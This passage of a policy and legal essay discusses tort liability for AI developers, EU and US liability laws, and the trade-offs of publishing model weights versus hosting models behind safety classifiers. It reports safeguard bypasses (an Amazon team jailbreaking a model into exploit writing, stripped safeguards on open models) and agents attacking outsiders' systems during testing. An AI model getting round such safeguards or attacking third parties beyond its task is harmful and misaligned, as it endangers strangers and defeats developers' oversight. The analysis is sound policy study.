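| High degree of risk of some harm | Low for a model that only produces text, higher for agents with tools | High, if only because of the number of users |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Disputed, and dependent on the model's abilities | Disputed, but higher for a model that can help with pathogens or major cyberattacks |
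| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Partly true, since isolation works until an agent finds a way out | Largely true, since no known safeguard is fully reliable |
| Not a matter of common usage | True, since very few companies do it | Doubtful, since chatbots are part of everyday life |
| Inappropriate to its location | Hardly relevant | Hardly relevant, except in places such as a power network |
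| Danger outweighs value to the community | Hard to know before the model is finished | Unlikely for most current models |

Under the factors, the case is stronger for training than for deployment, at least on common usage, but most injuries so far have come from deployment. Common usage also doesn't depend only on how many companies carry out an activity. Blasting counts as uncommon because few companies do it, even though everyone uses the roads it makes possible. But the *Restatement (Third)* treats gas mains as common, although one company may run all of them, because they reach most buildings in a town. A chatbot on most people's phones looks more like the gas main.

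The factor on reasonable care is probably the most important. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a chemical company after a toxic liquid leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. He also wrote that activities, rather than substances, are abnormally dangerous, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention treats chlorine according to its purpose. OpenAI could use his reasoning to argue that better isolation would have kept its agents out of Hugging Face. That argument would help OpenAI against strict liability, but it would concede much of a negligence claim.

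The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities is also harder to apply when a user causes the harm deliberately. Courts have generally refused to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. The doctrine therefore fits an agent that attacks a stranger unprompted much better than a chatbot that helps a fraudster.

### Weil's argument for strict liability

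The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems with unpredictable abilities as abnormally dangerous. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers who don't pay for the risks they impose on other people will take too many of them.
2. Under negligence, a developer pays only if a court can identify a reasonable precaution that it failed to take.
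3. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a developer may take every recognised precaution and still impose a serious risk.
4. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that remaining risk, and so give it a reason to look for better precautions or to wait.

Once the invented chatbot company has added the detector, a court applying the design defect test would probably leave the victims to bear the cost of the other 28 injuries, $140 million a year. If the company had to pay that sum instead, it would have good reason to spend $10 million on research that prevented five more injuries, which would otherwise cost it $25 million. Under the design defect test, a court could hardly fault the company for not having done research whose results nobody knew.

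Weil also addresses disasters that would bankrupt the developer or leave no courts to sue in, which the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter. He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of damage, and experts estimate that for every accident like it there was a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million per accident, which the court would add to the award.

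This is the weakest part of the proposal in practice, because the award depends almost entirely on the estimated risk. Punitive damages would be $1 million at a risk of one in a million and $10 billion at one in 100, and experts on AI risk disagree by at least that much. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages will satisfy the Constitution, and the ratio in this example is ten. Courts could still accept Weil's basic case for strict liability, which doesn't depend on punitive damages.

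A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI names the effect on innovation as the strongest argument against strict liability. It replies that developers would only have to pay for the harm they cause, so a system whose benefits exceed its harms should still be worth building. This assumes that the developer receives most of the benefits. If the chatbot in the example were worth $1 billion a year to its users but earned the company only $100 million, a $140 million bill would make it unprofitable, even though society as a whole gained. The company could raise its prices, unless the model is free, or the government could subsidise it. The objection is serious for products whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer. It is much weaker for agents that damage strangers' property, because there is little reason why those strangers should bear losses so that others can benefit.

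### Proposed American laws

Judges may be reluctant to extend the doctrine, so some campaigners want legislators to do it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for US states. The bill would classify the development, training and release of a frontier model as abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also leave existing claims for negligence and product liability in place and void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability.

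The bill excludes models made for one well-defined task in a constrained setting, so generality counts against the developer, whereas in the Betamax case a wide range of lawful uses protected the seller. Both approaches are reasonable for their purposes, because having many lawful uses is good evidence that a seller doesn't intend harm but also makes a product's behaviour harder to predict.

A companion bill on product liability, also from the Future of Life Institute, defines a "substantial alteration" of a model as a change by a third party that materially affects its capabilities, among other things. Any such law needs a definition like this to determine who is liable when a stranger has retrained a downloaded copy.

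The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That description fits the attacks on outsiders by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents. It doesn't obviously fit Adam Raine, who was a user, or the victim of a fraudster for whom a model wrote exactly the letter he requested. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which is also not law, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

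### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American judges are still debating. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, so a company cannot avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service. But the preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so European courts may have to draw a line between design and content like the one Judge Conway drew.

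A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness or propose a better design.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.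 These rules would help a family that has a few screenshots but no access to the model.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property. Loss of personal data also counts, but loss of data used for professional purposes does not. Maersk could not have used the directive to recover its losses from NotPetya, nor could a pensioner who lost only money to a fraudulent email.

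The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model as a hobby is therefore not liable under it, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a business that gives away its model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

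The directive does not cover most harm that occurs before a product is released, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. Victims of a test that goes wrong therefore depend mainly on national negligence law.

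### Liability without the label

A chatbot can do well on all three of the report's questions and still be defective. The app in the Garcia case sent its messages to the user who opened the conversation, their direct effects fell mainly on that user, and most of its uses were presumably lawful. Garcia alleged that the app was unsafe for a foreseeable kind of user and that its makers could have made it safer. She did not have to show that nobody could use it safely.

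Calling a model indiscriminate by nature would relieve a plaintiff of having to propose a better design, as comment e does for a very few products. It would also go further than any form of tort liability. Strict liability lets a blasting company keep blasting as long as it pays for the harm, whereas the law of war forbids armies to use an indiscriminate weapon even if they compensate the victims.

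The label would also give companies less reason to improve their products. A company that adds a crisis detector gains a defence under the design defect test and has fewer injuries to pay for under strict liability. If a court ruled against a model because of its nature, adding a detector would not change the verdict.

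## Open weights, restricted access and the decision to release

A developer has more influence over harm when it decides how to release a model than after somebody has been hurt and a lawsuit begins. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on machines it controls and choose who may use the model. In 2026, Chinese companies published the strongest models that anyone could download. Anthropic hosted a single model in two versions, one with strict safeguards for the public and one with fewer safeguards for a small group of security specialists.

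### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and 10,000 people download them within a week. The company then learns that the model is far better at planning cyberattacks than its tests had shown.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can delete its own download page, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded, and any of those people can post the file again. It can publish a repaired version, but only people who want the repair will install it, and an attacker will keep the original.

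The company also can't tell how serious the problem is, because it has no logs from the downloaded copies. It has to wait for victims or the police to report attacks, and even then it may not know which model the attacker used.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot refuse anyone access to them. Many developers publish weights under a licence that forbids criminal use. This gives them grounds to sue a business that breaks the terms, but a criminal who has the file can ignore the licence.

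A downloaded copy of an open-weight model includes the refusals trained into its weights, but people soon remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of versions of open models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025.

Developers can make an open-weight model harder to retrain for harmful use by leaving dangerous material out of its original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained this way withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining. But the models could still use the missing information if a user supplied it. The approach is also less promising for preventing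 hacking, which draws on the same skills as repairing software.

### How Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos

Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, in spring 2026 and judged it too good at hacking for general release. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a limited group of security specialists and companies that maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

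On 9 June the company released two successors, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with safeguards lifted in some areas. The main difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's output. If a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens if somebody seems to be distilling the model (collecting its answers in bulk to train a competitor). Fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered the classifiers.

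Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biologists. The table shows which safeguards applied to each.

| Version | Intended users | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | On | On |
| Mythos 5 for Project Glasswing | Security specialists and infrastructure companies | Lifted | On |
| Version for life sciences | Selected biology researchers | On | Lifted |

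In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to get around them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that its staff can notice an attempt before anyone uses the technique widely.

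Three days after the release, Anthropic had to withdraw both models because of the export controls described earlier. Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 6.58 p.m. Pacific time on 12 June and an error message at 6.59.

The controls followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier in place for every user. Anthropic could not have imposed the classifier on every user if the model's weights had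 been public.

By November Anthropic was selling a newer version on similar terms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the public model still passes many requests about hacking and biology to weaker models, and security teams and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions. The company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, but some eligible business customers may use Fable 5.2 without data retention until a new monitoring system is ready. Hosting a model lets a developer monitor its use, though customers who value privacy will press it not to keep their data.

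### One model with several sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic's tests suggest that they are not equally dangerous to offer to the public. One was the strongest hacking model available, while the other made no progress on the same kind of task. This makes it hard to call a model dangerous by nature, so anyone judging the danger from misuse has to specify which configured system they mean.

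One could object that the danger is in the weights and the classifiers only cover it up. This is partly right, because the classifiers are separate programs and would not travel with the file. If a thief stole Fable 5's weights, or Anthropic published them, whoever had the file would get most of what Mythos 5 offers, although the model might still refuse some requests because of its training. Somebody would soon remove those safeguards too, so a decision about publishing should be based on the model without any safeguards, while a decision about hosting should be based on the model with its classifiers in place.

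OpenAI followed this reasoning with gpt-oss. According to Özcan and colleagues, the company delayed the release in July 2025 and trained the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI published the weights after concluding that even the version trained for malicious tasks was not substantially more dangerous than models already available.

Some of a model's traits stay the same whatever safeguards surround it. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as prone to deception and other misaligned behaviour as Mythos 5 because they share an underlying model. Restricting access doesn't remove these traits. Mythos 5 later attacked a stranger's software project while being tested by a government institute, which is among the most trustworthy users a model could have. Choosing users carefully reduces the risk of misuse, but it does little to prevent harm that the user never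 asked for.

### Whether the effects of published weights can be limited

Opponents of open weights can borrow the second half of the legal test for indiscriminate weapons, the part on effects. Their argument would run roughly as follows:

1. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies or control what people do with them.
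3. So nobody can limit the effects of published weights.
4. So a model with published weights is indiscriminate by nature, at least if it can serve as a weapon.

The second step is true in practice. A government could prosecute people for keeping copies, but it couldn't find most of them. The weak point is the move from the second step to the third, which equates uncontrolled distribution with uncontrolled effects.

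A contagious disease does harm as it spreads, and each infection causes the next without anyone having to decide anything. NotPetya behaved in much the same way once its creators had released it. Model weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and that person may be able to limit the effects of their use very well. A thousand fraudsters with downloaded models might each write only to the pensioners they have chosen. The victims are no better off for having been chosen, but the harm comes from the number of people who have the tool, as it does with the Kalashnikov.

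The test in Article 51(4)(c) also applies to an attack, and it depends on whether the attacker, rather than the weapon's manufacturer, can limit the effects. If it depended on the manufacturer, every rifle would fail, since no manufacturer can recall a rifle from a militia that has captured it. States deal with distribution through other rules, such as the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, whose parties must refuse to export arms if they know that the buyer would use them for war crimes. A government can investigate a buyer before it approves a shipment of rifles, but when a model's weights are published, there is no buyer to investigate.

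The distinction between distribution and effects would no longer hold if a downloaded model could spread by itself. An agent that broke into computers and installed copies of itself, which then did the same, would be a worm. The person who launched it could lose control of its effects, and letter (c) would apply directly. But it would apply to that agent, with its tools and instructions, rather than to the weights alone, which would still do nothing on a student's laptop until the student typed something.

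So it fails as a legal argument for most published models. Its second step still gives developers a strong reason to be cautious, because they can't undo publication.

### Marginal risk

How much caution is reasonable depends on what attackers could already do. The marginal risk of a release is the harm people can do with the new model minus the harm they could have done without it, using search engines, textbooks, human accomplices or other models. Anthropic similarly describes "uplift" as help towards serious harm that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere.

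Judging by Anthropic's tests, the bypass described in the Amazon report gave attackers almost nothing new. The report seemed alarming because a restricted model had found vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one. But every other model Anthropic tried could do the same exploit task, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models.

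Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, since its two best models were switched off at the time. The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. By Anthropic's account, their technique didn't unlock the abilities that made Mythos 5 exceptional, so the weaker models' success is weak evidence about the marginal risk of publishing Mythos 5.

The general weakness of marginal risk as a test is that the baseline moves with each release. Özcan and colleagues make this complaint about gpt-oss, which OpenAI compared with models that were already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. If, to take an invented figure, each new open model let attackers do 5 per cent more harm than the one before, each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten releases would raise the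 harm by 63 per cent. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a date, or at what people could do without AI, though a fixed baseline would eventually rule out models that add no risk beyond that of models already available.

Marginal risk also depends on how long closed models stay ahead. The best open models now trail the best closed ones by some months, and in October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months. With a gap that short, withholding a model's weights mostly delays access to similar capabilities. But the delay can help if defenders use it to repair flaws before attackers get comparable models, as Project Glasswing was meant to let them do.

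Reports of actual attacks offer some support to both sides. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

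The rise is hard to reconcile with the view that open models add nothing to the risk, since more people will attempt an attack if it is cheaper. But the agency didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold accounts, so we can't tell from its warning how much harm a ban on open weights would have prevented. Refusing a user is also less effective in practice than in principle, because accounts are resold and the person typing may not be the customer the developer approved.

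The best-documented harm from open models involves much weaker ones. According to NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), people were using open models to make child sexual abuse images and fake intimate images. These models had well under 10 billion parameters, so a rule aimed at the largest models would not have covered them.

### Defenders and the concentration of power

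Restricted access favours the security specialists whom a developer has approved. A bank or a large software company can join a programme such as Project Glasswing, but the volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may never hear of it. If she asks Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in her own code, its classifiers will treat the request as suspicious. Anthropic admits that it set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. She can get this help from an open model without proving who she is.

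An open model helps both attackers and defenders, so whether it favours attack or defence depends on who makes better use of it. Attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all and then persuade everyone to install the fixes. But defenders have the source code and can test their software before releasing it. Wide access to the model could well favour defence in the long run for software that somebody actively maintains. It is less likely to help a hospital running equipment that nobody has updated in ten years.

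Human bodies cannot be patched like software, and vaccines take months at best. A developer could therefore sensibly publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but withhold one that is equally good at designing viruses.

Supporters of open weights also worry that when one company hosts the best model, it decides who counts as a legitimate security researcher and what a biologist may ask. Governments can put pressure on those decisions. In June, Fable 5 users worldwide lost access for more than two weeks because of a single government order. The order wasn't aimed at Americans, but they lost access too because Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough. A business in Nairobi or Lyon that had built its product on Fable 5 had no way to appeal, whereas nobody could have cut off a business running its own copy of an open model.

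This is a serious objection to restricted access, because a company that can recall a dangerous model can also cut off a customer it dislikes. Publishing weights spreads only part of that power, though. Very few organisations have the resources to train a frontier model, and running a large one well takes expensive chips. If the few companies that publish strong models stopped doing so, everyone else would have only the existing copies, which would fall further behind each month.

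A developer that hosts its model can limit its own power without giving up the ability to recall it. It could publish its rules for approving users, let an outside body hear appeals, and promise notice before withdrawing service, except in an emergency. These measures wouldn't bind a government, but they would address the complaint that the company answers to nobody.

### An example with and without recall

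The numbers in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous ability that its tests missed. If it does, attackers will find the ability and use it to do $20 million of harm a week for 100 weeks, until defenders have adapted.

If the developer hosts the model, it will notice the attacks and block them after four weeks. If the developer publishes the weights, the attacks will go on for the full 100 weeks. The last row of the table is for a scenario in which a rival publishes an equally dangerous model 26 weeks after the attacks begin. From then on, attackers could do the same harm without the first model, so that row includes only the first 26 weeks of harm from the first model.

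| Release | Weeks of harm | Harm if the ability exists | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted and blocked after four weeks | 4 | $80 million | $4 million |
| Open weights, no comparable rival | 100 | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Open weights, rival after 26 weeks | 26 | $520 million | $26 million |

Without a rival, being able to recall the model reduces the expected harm by $96 million. If publishing the weights would benefit users by $60 million more than hosting, the developer should host, because the reduction in harm is larger than the lost benefit. It should publish only if it can reduce the chance of a hidden dangerous ability to below about 3 per cent, perhaps by testing for longer.

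With a rival on the way, publishing adds only $22 million of expected harm, and the same $60 million of benefit justifies it. This is the best argument for open weights in a competitive market. But the rival can reason the same way, so each developer may publish because it expects the other to, even though both would have hosted their models if each could have relied on the other to do the same.

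The value of recall also depends on how quickly the hosting company detects the attacks. If detection took 50 weeks, the expected harm would be $50 million, half that of publishing the weights. Recall stops only future use, so it doesn't bring back stolen data or disable malware that an attacker has already written with the model's help.

The example leaves out the worst cases. If the hidden ability could lead to a pandemic, even a week might be too long, and recall would be worth much less than never releasing the ability in any form. Comparing averages also misses that a society can absorb a certain loss of $100 million more easily than a 5 per cent chance of losing $2 billion, even though the expected harm is the same.

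### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, widening access step by step and watching what happens at each one. NTIA quotes a proposal that developers should publish weights only after a period of hosted access in which no substantial harm has emerged. In the example, this trial period would lower the 5 per cent before the developer gave up the power to recall the model.

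A trial run can mislead because the hosted model has outer safeguards that the published model will lack. Months without an incident may show that the classifiers work but reveal little about the model without them. A developer would learn more by also running a test like OpenAI's, in which the developer's own staff try to make the model as dangerous as possible.

Özcan and colleagues suggest another intermediate step, in which developers give the weights of the most capable models only to verified users for approved purposes. This would let a hospital or university run a model privately. But a single careless or disloyal recipient could make the weights public. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

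The abilities of hosted models also spread, though more slowly. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and warns that the resulting models could lack suitable safeguards. A developer that restricts access can therefore delay the spread of an ability and reduce the number of people who have it, but it probably can't keep the ability to itself forever.

The company has since slowed down further by pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Dario Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause suggests that even a company that profits from hosting models behind classifiers does not think this always makes them safe enough to offer. Amodei can end the pause whenever Anthropic is satisfied with its filters, and the company can still withdraw a model if that judgment turns out to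 be wrong.

### From the NTIA report to the MONITOR Act

In 2024 the US government considered whether it should make any of these decisions itself. NTIA compared three policies on the weights of powerful models: restricting their publication, monitoring the risks while building the ability to respond, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. It thought restrictions might keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, but could also slow safety research and drive talent abroad. If other countries kept publishing, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. That July the agency recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions then, but didn't rule them out.

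That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024, when there was little evidence of serious harm from the largest open models. But monitoring works best if a government can act on what it finds. Officials can wait for evidence that a hosted model is causing harm and then order the developer to stop, but once a model's weights are public, evidence from actual attacks can only inform decisions about later models.

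The point about other countries has become more pressing now that the leading open models are Chinese. The United States could forbid its agencies to use them or its cloud companies to host them. Such rules might reduce the risk of hidden flaws in American systems, and would shield American developers from cheap competition. But they would do very little to stop a hacker in another country, who could still download the weights. The security case for limiting who uses Chinese models is therefore separate from the case against open weights in general, and much of the evidence for one does not support the other.

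Congress now has bills that would go beyond monitoring. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations by independent organisations and could block dangerous models. The rival FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models inside the companies, even before the companies used them internally.

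Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration's early-access programme is officially voluntary, but the June export controls showed that officials could get a model withdrawn when they wanted to. Under a licensing law, developers would at least know beforehand what they had to prove, and to whom.

Requiring approval before release makes most sense for open weights, because no one can block their release afterwards. For a hosted model, a regulator could approve a limited release, study the results and tighten the conditions later. A sensible regulator would therefore require more evidence for publishing a model's weights than for hosting the model, and would have to assess the published model without its safeguards. Applying the same standard to both would be either too strict for hosted models or too lenient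 for open ones.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announces another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A company can do that to the copies it runs, as Anthropic did in June, but not to copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves. If the requirement applied to downloaded copies, it would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model the bill covered.

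Developers might challenge such a ban in court. Some who advised NTIA argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code. Others disagree, and the comparison is imperfect, because people can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but hardly anyone can learn anything by reading billions of weights. A rule limited to models that had failed a specific test for dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than a rule against all open releases. It would also exempt the great majority of open models, which are too weak to add much to what attackers already have.
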